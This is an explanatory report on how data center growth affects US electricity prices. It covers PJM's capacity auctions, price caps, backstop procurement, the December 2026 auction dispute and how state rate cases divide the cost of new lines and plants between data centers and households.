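# Data centers, households and the electric grid: who gets power, who pays, and who can build AI

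## How is electricity shared out and priced, and what do data centers change?

A data center is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Servers for artificial intelligence (AI) draw far more power than ordinary ones and are packed tightly together. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 one rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households. Data center developers mostly want power from the same grid that serves homes, shops and factories. Public rules, many of which predate the AI boom, determine who connects to that grid, what each customer pays and who loses power in a shortage.

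### From the plant to the bill

Power plants feed high-voltage transmission lines, which carry electricity over long distances. Near a town, a substation lowers the voltage and passes the power to the distribution system, the local poles, wires and transformers. Very large customers often connect directly to the transmission lines. The grid stores little electricity, so supply has to match use at every moment. In much of the United States, a grid operator keeps the two matched by telling plants to produce more or less through the day. The largest operator is PJM, which covers 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

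In *The Power Line* (2026), PPL Electric Utilities breaks down the bill of a Pennsylvania household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month at January 2026 rates. Of each dollar, 48 cents goes to buying electricity, 17 cents to transmission, 27 cents to local delivery, and 8 cents to state mandates and taxes.

The 48 cents pays for two products, energy and capacity. Energy is electricity used over time, measured in megawatt-hours. Capacity is the ability to supply electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts, and a plant is paid for it whether or not it runs. In PJM in 2025, energy averaged $47.98 per megawatt-hour and capacity added $12.98, according to David Gardiner and Associates' *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026), so capacity made up about a fifth of the combined price. Applying that ratio to PPL's 48 cents gives the split below, which is rough because a utility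 buys ahead and its prices can differ from the regional average. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the items in the first three rows.

| Part of the bill | Cents in each dollar | What the money buys | Who controls the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | about 38 | The electricity itself | Wholesale market, under FERC's rules |
| Capacity | about 10 | Plants' readiness to run | PJM's yearly auction, under FERC's rules |
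| Transmission | 17 | High-voltage lines | FERC |
| Distribution | 27 | Local wires, metering, customer service | State utility commission |
| Mandates and taxes | 8 | Efficiency and assistance programs, taxes | Legislators and the state commission |

Each cost's share varies a good deal by place and also changes over time. Rhode Island Energy (2026) charged a household $144.28 for 500 kilowatt-hours in April 2026, and a fifth of that went to public policy programs, mostly for renewable energy. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, reported that capacity rose from 6.5 percent of PJM's wholesale power cost in 2024 to 15.8 percent in 2025. Energy has risen by more in dollars, though capacity gets most of the attention. Energy averaged $73.42 per megawatt-hour from January to May 2026, which included the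 coldest weeks of the year. In a presentation, David Lapp (2026), who heads Maryland's office for residential utility customers, named energy, capacity and transmission as the three costs through which data centers affect household bills.

### Energy against capacity: a worked case

A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year. Delmarva Power's *Delaware's Energy Problem* (2026) gives average household use as 811 kilowatt-hours a month, so about 90,000 such households use the same energy and also draw 100 megawatts on average. But households tend to use more power at the same times. Suppose that together they draw 250 megawatts on the hottest evening of the year.

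At PJM's average 2025 price, the energy would cost the households and the data center about $42 million a year each. The households would actually pay somewhat more, because power is more expensive in the evening. Capacity costs differ because the grid needs 250 megawatts of plants for the households and 100 for the data center. At $325 per megawatt per day, the price in PJM's July 2026 auction, capacity would cost about $30 million a year for the households and $12 million for the data center, before adding the reserve margin, the supply that operators hold above the forecast peak.

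So a steady data center is cheap to serve per unit of energy, as the industry argues. The IEA likens it to an airline route, where reliable passenger numbers let the airline lower the average fare. The argument holds on a grid with plants to spare. On a tight grid, the addition to the peak matters, and the data center is also running on the hottest evening. The peak rises from 250 megawatts to 350, so somebody has to build another 100 megawatts of capacity or keep an old plant open. A data center that could shut down for the 50 worst hours of the year would add nothing to the peak, if those hours covered it. It would give up 5,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.6 percent of its annual use.

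### Who decides what

The Federal Power Act gives FERC, the federal energy regulator, authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. States keep authority over power plants, local distribution and retail sales. Grid operators such as PJM run the wholesale markets and the transmission system under a tariff, a set of prices and terms they must file with FERC.

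Utilities own the wires, bill customers, and choose some of the projects that customers pay for. *Electricity Costs Explained* (2026), a fact sheet on Ohio bills, distinguishes transmission lines planned regionally through PJM from local ones that the utilities identify themselves; FERC approves the formulas for recovering the cost of both. A state utility commission sets distribution charges in a proceeding called a rate case, but these charges are only part of the bill. The District of Columbia's commission (DCPSC) estimates in *Understanding Your Electric Bill* that it regulates about 27 percent of a standard bill from Pepco, the local utility. Town and county councils don't set electricity prices, but they commonly control zoning, and a developer who can't get a building permit can't use a grid connection.

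Data centers generally buy power at retail, which states regulate, but many draw it from interstate transmission lines, which the federal government regulates. FERC became more involved in June 2026, when its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) directed PJM and the owners of PJM's lines to defend or amend their terms for serving large loads. The order suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of 50 megawatts or more, connected at more than 69 kilovolts, and not sharing a power plant's own connection to the grid.

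### Two ways to pay for a power plant

For most of the 20th century, a utility built its own plants and sold the output to its own customers. About 30 years ago, FERC wrote rules for regional wholesale markets, and around two-thirds of the country now lies in a grid operator's region, according to R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays* (2026), a think tank's newsletter. In the PJM region, utilities in some states still own generation, while Maryland and others leave supply to the market, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Residential Retail Electricity Prices* (2026).

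Where the utility owns the power plants, data center demand affects household bills slowly. The utility forecasts the new demand, asks the state commission to approve a plant, and collects the cost from customers over decades. Rate cases determine how that cost is divided among them. If the data center opens and pays its share, it can help cover costs that existing customers already pay. If it never opens, the remaining customers may be left paying for the plant, which is called a stranded cost.

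Where the utility buys its power, data center demand affects households through the market price. PJM's capacity auction pays old and new plants in an area the same clearing price, so a forecast of more data centers raises what households pay even for decades-old plants. Their bills can go up before a data center opens, or even if it never does. Lahvis and colleagues describe New Jersey's customers as "directly and fully exposed" to these markets, and they found that most of the recent capacity revenue went to owners of existing plants. In exchange, investors carry much of the risk that a plant turns out not to be needed. This arrangement worked well for New Jersey while supply was ample.

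### How much power data centers use

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 million megawatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reported a higher tally of 256 terawatt-hours, or 6 percent, from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. A year's growth probably explains some of the gap, and different counting methods the rest. The IEA puts worldwide data center use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17 percent in a year, with use at AI-focused sites up 50 percent.

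Smith and colleagues' central forecast is that US data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or 11.8 percent of national use, within a range of 521 to 843. They compare this with the IEA's 2025 forecast of about 430 and a 2026 range of roughly 390 to 800 from the research institute EPRI. The gap between the lowest and highest of these numbers is more than twice what US data centers used in 2024.

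Much of that gap depends on how heavily the chips will be used. Smith and colleagues multiplied forecast server shipments by the power each server draws. When they cut AI chip shipments by 15 percent, the 2030 total fell to 578 terawatt-hours. When they raised both the idle power and the utilization of the servers that answer users' requests from 20 to 30 percent, it rose to 782. Because they lacked better data, they counted all the world's custom AI chips as if companies installed them in the United States, which pushes the total up. They also did not model how a shortage of grid power might change the trend, so their estimate is closer to what the chips would use if connected to the grid.

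The IEA gives more weight to bottlenecks. It forecasts that data centers worldwide will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, some 3 percent of global demand and close to what it projected a year earlier. For the United States, the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total electricity use will grow by more than 420 terawatt-hours over five years. Smith and colleagues expect data centers alone to add 457 over six. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless other use barely grows, but Smith and colleagues, drawing on the industry's reliability body, expect other use to grow by twice as much as data center use.

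Data center demand is also concentrated in certain areas, which national totals hide. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports an EPRI forecast that data centers could pass 20 percent of electricity use by 2030 in Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming, among other states. FERC cites a forecast that PJM's peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts (32,000 megawatts) from 2024 to 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of those gigawatts. The utility AES Ohio expects 6.3 gigawatts of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

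Peak forecasts are less reliable than energy forecasts because they depend on how much capacity developers request. Smith and colleagues' 649 terawatt-hours work out to an average draw of 74 gigawatts, yet they estimate that data centers would need 148 gigawatts of grid connections, since a site uses only about half of what it reserves. The other half covers backup equipment and maintenance. Operators also fill their buildings gradually, so a connection can sit partly idle for years. Some requests are also speculative, meaning that the developer may never build the project or has applied in several places at once. A developer who needs one site and doesn't know which utility will answer first has good reason to apply to five. All five utilities then include the data center in their forecasts, though at most one will supply it.

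### Why supply lags

A developer can build a data center in perhaps two years. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows bottlenecks lasting up to six years among gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and new buyers have to wait behind those orders. A transmission line needs a route, permits and the consent of many landowners. A gas plant on the data center's own land still needs turbines, and the IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand.

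Connection studies no longer explain much of the slow growth in PJM's power supply, though they were once the obvious cause. According to *Electricity Costs Explained*, projects totalling about 53,000 megawatts have finished their studies and hold agreements to connect, but developers are building very little of it. They blame global supply chains, financing, and state and local permits. PJM connected 12,400 megawatts of new supply over the last three years, or about 4,000 a year before subtracting the plants that closed, while peak demand is forecast to grow by more than 5,000 a year.

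High prices have not closed the gap so far. Lahvis and colleagues point out that PJM's auction guarantees a price for only one year, which gives little assurance to a lender financing a plant that will take decades to pay off. Investors also have to guess whether the forecast data centers will be built and whether the auction rules will change before the plant opens.

In the earlier example, a 100-megawatt data center and 90,000 households share a grid with 320 megawatts of plants. On the hottest evening they need 350 megawatts. Until someone builds another 30 megawatts of plants, regulators and the grid operator have three options. They can make the data center wait to connect. They can let the price rise until some customers use less or the owner of an old plant decides not to close it, in which case everyone buying at that price pays more. Or they can connect everyone, hold the price down,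 and cut 30 megawatts of power to some customers that evening.

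## How does data center demand raise what households pay for power plant capacity?

PJM has mostly let the price of capacity rise. Its capacity auction cleared at $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 and at $269.92 for the following year, and the three auctions since then have all cleared above $320. It is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from data centers, because PJM changed some of its rules over the same period.

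### How the auction sets a price

PJM holds a main auction for each delivery year, which runs from June through May. It normally holds the auction three years ahead, but delays have shortened the lead time, and the July 2026 auction for 2028/29 came only 23 months before the year begins. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) is detailed enough to follow that auction from start to finish.

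1. PJM forecasts the region's peak demand. Utilities report the large new customers they expect, and PJM adjusts the forecast to include them. The forecast peak for 2028/29 works out to about 166,000 megawatts. Data centers make up 21,470 of those, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a presentation by the company that serves as PJM's independent watchdog. In the forecast for 2025/26 they made up 7,927.
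2. PJM works out how much capacity would limit shortages to one day in ten years. For 2028/29 the answer was plants with a combined rating 20 percent above the peak, or about 199,000 megawatts. Plants break down and solar panels produce nothing at night, so PJM credits each type with only a fraction of its rating, about 78 percent on average. That leaves a requirement of 156,013 credited megawatts, the unit for all the auction's prices and quantities.
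3. PJM draws a demand curve, which sets a high price if the auction falls short of the requirement and a lower one as the surplus grows. A higher forecast shifts the whole curve, so PJM will pay more for the same quantity.
4. Owners of power plants offer their capacity, each naming a minimum price. Existing plants generally have to take part. PJM also limits what they may ask when a few large owners could otherwise dictate the price, as it did in July. Customers can offer to cut their own use on request, which the industry calls demand response.
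5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until the offers meet the demand curve. Every accepted plant gets the price at that point. A nuclear plant whose owner would have taken $50 gets the same $325 as a gas plant whose owner asked for $320.
6. PJM charges each utility or retail supplier for its customers' share of the peak, which depends on their use in the grid's five highest summer hours, as Liu (2026), in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*, explains. The supplier passes the cost on.

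Small changes in the demand forecast now move the capacity price a long way. In the three auctions up to 2024/25, at least 8,500 megawatts of offers went unsold each time, so PJM could have met several thousand megawatts of new demand from plants already willing to sell. In the four auctions since, only about 800 to 1,400 megawatts went unsold. Almost no plants are left to meet extra demand, so it moves the price up the auction's demand curve instead.

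### What a household pays

For a household that uses 2 kilowatts in those five summer hours, capacity costs 5.8 cents a day, or $1.76 a month, at a price of $28.92 per megawatt-day. At $325, it costs 65 cents a day, or $19.77 a month. The table shows the same calculation for each of the last five auctions, using the prices in PJM's report. The reserve margins include plants that some utilities supply to their own customers outside the auction.

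| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | PJM's simulated price without the cap | Auction total | Reserve margin bought (target) | Monthly cost for a 2-kilowatt household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | $1.76 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | $16.42 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | $20.02 |
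| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | $20.28 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | $19.77 |

A real bill can differ from this calculation for two reasons. First, PJM multiplies each customer's peak by a factor that adds the 20 percent reserve and then applies the discount for plants' credited value. These nearly cancel, so the factor for 2028/29 is 0.94, which lowers the household's cost to about $18.59. Second, the calculation assumes that the household's supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price. Some suppliers own plants or signed contracts at other prices, so PJM warns that the $16.4 billion total is higher than what customers will pay.

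### The price cap

The last three prices are the price cap. After the 2024 auction, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, reached an agreement with PJM on a price cap and floor, which FERC approved in April 2025. They were due to expire after two auctions, and in January 2026 the trade publication Utility Dive reported that PJM would hold the next auction without them. PJM later extended them to two more auctions. PJM (2026) said it coordinated the extension with FERC and the governors of all 13 states in the region. Power Magazine reported that the cap and floor now run through the 2029/30 delivery year.

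The cap has stayed at $256.75 per megawatt-day of a plant's rated capacity, but each year PJM converts it into a price per megawatt-day of credited capacity. That conversion caused the fall from $333.44 to $325, and the grid was no less short of capacity.

PJM recalculated the results of the July 2026 auction without the price cap. The price would have been about $555 in most of the region and $777 in northern Illinois, and the total cost would have risen from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. The household in the example would have paid almost $34 a month. PJM would have bought only 77 more megawatts for the extra $13.3 billion, because nearly every plant had already sold its capacity at the capped price.

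The cap was probably a very good deal for customers over one auction. But PJM's rerun uses the offers that owners made knowing about the cap, and PJM says it can't tell what they would have offered without one. The cap also affects people outside the auction, such as a developer deciding whether to order a gas turbine for 2031. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable and that PJM was heading for an "intervention doom loop."

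### How much of the price comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much data centers add to the cost of each auction by removing existing and forecast data centers from the load forecast and recalculating the cost. For the July 2026 auction, the difference was $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, it was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, according to Utility Dive.

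Data centers pay part of this cost themselves. They make up about 13 percent of the forecast peak, so if all of them open and pay in proportion to their share, they would cover roughly $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. All other customers would pay $14.3 billion, about $4.2 billion more than the $10.1 billion in the rerun. If the new data centers never open, the increase for other customers would be even larger, at nearly $6 billion for that year's capacity.

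The rerun also leaves much of the price unexplained. If PJM had bought the same amount of capacity for $10.1 billion, the price would have been about $200 per megawatt-day, roughly seven times the 2024/25 price. The price floor accounts for some of that, since it keeps the price from falling below $175 even when there is plenty of supply. Plant closures and PJM's new way of crediting plants also contributed, and the monitor says data centers did not cause the whole increase.

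The estimate may be somewhat high because it takes the existing plants as given, and some of them are still open because of the high price. PJM (2025) reported that after the 2024 auction, owners withdrew plans to close 17 generating units totaling about 1,100 megawatts. Without data centers, more of those units would probably have closed, and the price in the rerun would have been higher.

But the cap and floor hold the price between $175 and $325, so a rerun can't change the cost of July's 138,318 megawatts by more than about $7.6 billion, however many data centers PJM adds to the forecast. This is probably why the monitor's estimate for the latest auction is below the average of the earlier three, even though the forecast contains far more data centers.

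Households began paying these costs in June 2025, when the first expensive delivery year started. The monitor calculates that wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 and would have cost $103.40 without the effect of data centers on capacity prices. For a household using 811 kilowatt-hours a month, the difference is about $9 a month. The amount added to its retail bill depends on when its supplier bought and at what price.

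### Is PJM's modeling to blame?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to the AI industry, instead blames PJM's own modeling. Its customers would like this to be true, but the argument is worth taking seriously, partly because some of the best evidence for it comes from the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics. In 2024 PJM introduced a stricter way of crediting plants for what they can deliver in an emergency. The monitor estimated that this change alone raised revenue in that year's auction by about $4.4 billion, or nearly 50 percent, according to Utility Dive. It wrote that prices partly reflected "PJM decisions about the definition of supply and demand."

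PJM (2024) disputed this, accusing the monitor of ignoring some of its own recent recommendations. PJM also argued that different rules for modeling risk and crediting plants would have raised the price to the maximum across the whole region.

The monitor's two estimates can both be right. Suppose a grid has a surplus of 5 megawatts. Data centers then add 4 megawatts of demand, and a stricter rule removes 4 megawatts of credited supply, so the grid is 3 megawatts short. Reversing either change alone would eliminate the shortage and the high price. The entire increase can therefore be attributed to either change, so the two estimates shouldn't be added together, and neither refutes the other.

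PJM changed how it credits plants before the 2025/26 auction, so that change alone can't explain why the market kept getting tighter afterward. Over the next three auctions, PJM's simulated price without a cap rose from $389 to $555, while forecast data center demand grew from 11,993 to 21,470 megawatts. PJM credited plants more generously in the latest auction, which is largely why gas plants offered 5,550 more credited megawatts than in the previous one. The region still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, compared with 6,517 in the previous auction.

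PJM also added to that shortfall by raising its target. The reserve margin it aims for rose from 18.6 percent in the 2026/27 auction to 20 percent in the next. That increase accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the 14.7 percent it bought for 2028/29 and the 20 percent it wanted. But PJM sets the target by modeling how often shortages would occur, and the demand in that model includes data centers. PJM describes a shortfall of this size as running the grid with slimmer reserves and more risk, which doesn't mean blackouts are coming.

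The critics' strongest case is against the forecast. In the fall of 2026, utilities in PJM's region lowered their forecasts of large loads. PJM had planned a special purchase to fill the 6.8-gigawatt shortfall, but analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that after the revisions it might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the lower forecasts are right, customers will pay the capped price in 2028/29 partly because the earlier forecasts included data centers that won't be built by then.

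Joseph Bowring, the president of PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants to take data centers out of PJM's capacity auction because nobody knows how many will arrive. On March 4, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring argues that they can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, since everyone in the auction pays the same price.

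### Why high prices have brought so little new supply

The July auction attracted 525 megawatts of new supply, 317 from new plants and 208 from upgrades. At $325 per megawatt-day, this new capacity will earn about $62 million in the year, less than half a percent of the auction's $16.4 billion total. Constellation Energy, which sold 18,875 megawatts, expects about $2.2 billion, while Vistra expects $1.3 billion and Talen Energy $1.2 billion.

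Economists expect high prices to attract competitors, and at first they seemed to. The 2026/27 auction brought in 2,669 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, the first increase in four auctions, and a separate PJM program to speed up projects drew more than 11,000 megawatts of proposals. But new supply fell to 774 megawatts in the next auction and 525 in the one after. Coal plants also offered 3,541 fewer megawatts in July than in the previous auction, mainly because their owners plan to close them.

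The shortages of turbines and transformers and the slow permits explain much of this, and so does the short lead time. Nobody can build a new gas plant by June 2028 in response to a July 2026 price, and PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, made the same point about developers after the auction. PJM normally gives developers three years.

The industry's trade groups each have an explanation that suits their members. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities that would like to build their own plants, says the present system benefits generation owners and fails to attract supply. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents those owners, says they have proposed tens of gigawatts of projects but face obstacles in permitting and connection. These claims can both be true, because a price that can't get a new plant built within the delivery year will mostly reward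 existing plants, whatever their owners are trying to build.

Constraints on construction don't explain why offers of demand response fell by 277 megawatts in July, since a factory that agrees to shut down on a few hot afternoons doesn't need a turbine. Clara Summers of the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, told Utility Dive that the drop showed that "something isn't working." Nobody seems to have a good explanation for it.

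The one-year price is the other obstacle, as PJM acknowledged in May 2026. But Lahvis and colleagues warn that longer commitments shift risk onto customers. If demand is then lower than expected, the customers still owe the money.

### The backstop purchase

PJM's rules require a backstop auction, a special purchase of additional capacity, if three main auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point below the target reserve margin. The last two have done so. The White House and governors in the region did not want to wait for a third. Early in 2026 the administration asked PJM to hold a special auction by September, but PJM scheduled it for March 2027. In April, FERC's commissioners sharply criticized the later date, according to a post on the industry forum Energy Central.

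On July 31, PJM asked FERC for permission to buy 6,831 megawatts of capacity, the shortfall from the July auction, for delivery from June 2028, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. The contracts would last up to 15 years, long enough for a developer to borrow against them. Even at $325 per megawatt-day, the capacity would cost about $810 million a year, or $12 billion over 15 years, and developers would probably want a higher price.

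The dispute is about who would owe that $12 billion. PJM would assign the costs to utilities and leave it to the states to ensure that data centers paid them instead of households. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM said the plan's success depended on states taking these steps. If a state commission did nothing, all customers would share the cost.

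The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's residential customers, objected that Maryland's share of 15 years of payments would be based on forecasts its utilities had submitted to secure capacity for one year. The state's commission had not checked those forecasts. If a data center cancelled in the fourth year, someone else would have to make the remaining 11 years of payments.

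The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, had proposed a different arrangement in February in its *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026). Data centers would preferably bring their own new generation. Those that didn't would have to state how much 15-year capacity they wanted, and PJM would buy it for them, along with matching reserves. The main auction would cover everyone else. This would put the risk on the companies that know most about whether the data centers will open. It would also require them to sign for the capacity, and a developer who has applied in five places would presumably sign in only one, so I expect the forecast megawatts would fall quite a lot.

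FERC approved only part of PJM's plan at the end of September because it had concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM had meant to start accepting offers on September 30 but postponed the purchase. PJM then revised the plan, and the consulting firm ICF judged that the new version carried less risk for utilities. Liu reports that the purchase is now on hold until spring 2027. Even the part that FERC approved may be overturned, because Ohio's consumer advocate is contesting federal approval of a capacity auction, according to WVXU's *Could a special auction drive up your power costs?* (2026).

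The delay may have saved customers a lot of money. At $325 per megawatt-day, 630 megawatts would cost about $1.1 billion over 15 years, roughly a tenth of the original purchase. If PJM had bought on schedule in October, it would have committed to the larger amount just as the forecasts were falling.

### The December 2026 auction

The same forecasting problem applies to the next main auction, which covers June 2029 through May 2030. PJM is due to take bids from December 9 through December 15 and plans to publish the results on December 22. After conversion, the price cap is $337.83 per megawatt-day and the floor is $181.91. For the household with 2 kilowatts of peak demand, the difference between the cap and the floor is about $9.50 a month.

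Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), an August letter to PJM's board, pointed out that PJM was introducing a stricter review of large loads for its next forecast. PJM usually finishes that forecast in February, two months too late for a December auction. PJM (2026) answered that it had proposed to take new large loads out of the demand curve unless they brought their own new capacity. That would have solved much of the problem, but the proposal was part of a wider plan for curtailing such customers. FERC rejected the plan in October, and PJM went back to counting the new loads in the curve.

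On November 18, consumer advocates from five states asked PJM to postpone the auction, and the market monitor also supported a delay (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused a week later, and on November 27 the advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois filed a complaint with FERC. They want PJM to remove large data centers from the forecast, buy capacity for them separately, and keep the same price cap when it eventually holds the auction. They cite the monitor's estimate that going ahead with the auction would add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs because of data centers.

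The board's chair, Paula Conboy, replied that the date had been set since November 2024, that a postponement days before the start would disrupt the market, and that the cap already protects customers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). The advocates answer that the cap limits the price of each megawatt but doesn't stop PJM from buying too many. They have a point, because the monitor's upper figure of $10 billion only makes sense if PJM would also buy less. If PJM buys as much as it did in July, the gap between the cap and the floor is worth about $7.9 billion.

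Conboy's other, more serious argument is that if PJM takes data centers out of the forecast and they open anyway, it will have bought too little capacity, and some plants that it turned away may have closed. The advocates propose buying that capacity in a separate auction, though no such auction exists yet, and agreeing on one can take a long time, as with the backstop. But they note that a postponement would still leave PJM up to two and a half years before the capacity is due, more than it had in July.

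PJM's lawyers also told FERC that uncertainty about data centers is no different from other uncertainties in a forecast. That is hard to accept after a fall in which the utilities' revisions may have cut the planned backstop purchase by about 90%.

As of December 4, FERC had not ruled on the delay, and the auction remained on schedule. FERC gave the parties until December 17, two days after bidding closes, to respond to the complaint and rejected the advocates' request for a shorter deadline. The advocates had asked for a ruling by December 8 because court decisions and FERC's own practice make it hard to rerun an auction or refund customers once the results are in.

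## How do rate cases split the cost of new lines and plants?

PJM's auction sets the price of capacity, but state commissions decide in rate cases who pays for power lines, and for power plants in states where utilities own them. For transmission lines, FERC approves the total cost and the state commission chooses how to divide it among customers.

### From allowed revenue to rates

A rate case first sets how much revenue the utility may collect in a year. This revenue covers running costs, a yearly share of past spending on equipment (depreciation), and a return on the spending not yet recovered. Shareholders' profit comes from that return, so building more increases the utility's profit.

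The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) decided a rate case brought by Dominion, the state's largest utility. Dominion asked for $822 million more in 2026 and a further $345 million in 2027. After a nine-day hearing, the commission allowed $565.7 million and $209.9 million, which raised a typical household's monthly bill by $11.24 in the first year and $2.36 in the second. Much of the dispute was over profit. Dominion wanted a 10.4 percent return on shareholders' money, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argued for 8.9 percent, and the commission chose 9.8 percent.

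The commission also counted Dominion's forecast spending for data centers only for projects with a signed service agreement or with construction authorizations signed or pending. This test is much stricter than the one PJM applied to its forecasts, though Dominion can recover further spending later if it proves needed and prudent.

Data centers and households both want to limit the total a utility can collect from customers, but their interests conflict when the commission divides that total between them. The utility sorts its costs by function into generation, transmission, distribution and customer service, and then by what makes each cost grow. Fuel costs grow with energy use, the costs of lines and plants mostly with peak demand, and the costs of meters and billing with the number of customers. The commission then assigns costs to each class of customers (residential, commercial, industrial)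 according to its share of the relevant measure. Within a class, everyone pays the same published rates.

Rate cases rely on the principle of cost causation, which holds that customers should pay the costs they cause. Applying it takes a lot of judgment. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard paper on data centers and utility rates, point out that each party submits a study showing that cost causation favors its own side, and that courts rarely overturn the commission's choice.

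### One line, divided four ways

Suppose a utility with a million customers spends $300 million on a line to serve a new 500-megawatt data center. With the data center connected, the utility's system peaks at 5,000 megawatts, and it sells 26 million megawatt-hours a year, including 4.4 million to the data center.

| How the commission divides the line | Data center pays | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|
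| By number of customers | $300 | nearly $300 million |
| By share of peak demand | $30 million | $270 million |
| By share of energy | about $50 million | about $250 million |
| Assigned directly to the data center | $300 million | nothing |

Nobody would seriously divide the cost of a transmission line by number of customers, but the other three methods all have defenders. Dividing it by peak demand makes sense for a line that strengthens the whole grid, but looks odd for a line built because one customer asked for it, since that customer pays a tenth of the cost.

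The $300 million also leaves out the return. Shareholders supply 52 percent of the money and earn Virginia's 9.8 percent. Assuming 5 percent interest on the rest, the return starts at about $22.5 million a year. Depreciation over 40 years adds $7.5 million a year. So the line costs customers about $30 million in its first year and roughly $760 million over its life, before taxes and maintenance. If the commission divides the cost by peak demand, the household from the previous section, with a peak of 2 kilowatts, pays about a dollar a month at first. One such line adds little to a household's bill, but AEP Ohio, the utility for much of central Ohio, at one point had proposals for sixty times as much load.

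If the data center closes after 15 years, the utility has recovered $112.5 million of the line's cost, and the other $187.5 million is stranded. If the commission assigned the line directly, the other customers, who had paid nothing for it, take on the $187.5 million, plus about as much again in return on investment if the utility keeps earning on the balance. If the commission shared the line by peak, the data center has paid only $11.25 million of the $300 million, and everyone else will eventually pay the remaining $288.75 million. The loss shrinks if another large customer starts using the line. A commission could also make shareholders absorb some of it, but Martin and Peskoe say that regulators seldom make utilities pay for their mistakes.

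### The case that households are subsidizing data centers

Martin and Peskoe argue that the old methods assumed growth came from many small customers, so everyone caused new costs and benefited from the growth. When a few companies cause most of the growth, the same formulas make households pay much of the bill.

Their best evidence is on transmission. In July 2024 Virginia's largest utility applied to build a $23 million project for one data center. The commission's staff concluded that the project probably wouldn't be needed yet without the data center. Under the rates then in force, residential customers would pay about half of the cost, as in the shared line example but on a smaller scale.

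The costs of regional lines are split the same way, but the sums are larger. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing plant retirements and data center growth, mainly in Virginia. PJM's formula assigned about 10 percent of the cost, or $500 million, to Maryland's utilities. Maryland's commission assigns about 66 percent of transmission costs to households on average, which comes to $330 million for lines that many of those households did little to make necessary. PJM argues that new lines make the grid more reliable and power cheaper for everybody. That is partly true, and the retirements would have required some of the lines anyway, but it's hard to see how this justifies charging households two thirds of Maryland's share.

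A data center can also reduce its share after the utility has built for it. Many large customers pay for transmission according to their use in the hour when the whole system peaks. If the 500-megawatt data center runs its own generators in that hour and takes only 100 megawatts from the grid, the system's peak falls to 4,600 megawatts and the data center's share of the line falls from $30 million to about $6.5 million. The line still costs $300 million, so other customers pay the difference. Cutting use at the peak saves money if the utility knows about it in advance and builds less, which is why Martin and Peskoe want data centers to commit to these cuts before they connect.

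New power plants could shift more costs from data centers to other customers than new lines could. Indiana Michigan Power expects data centers to raise its peak demand from 2,800 megawatts to 7,000, and utilities generally spread the cost of new plants across all customer classes.

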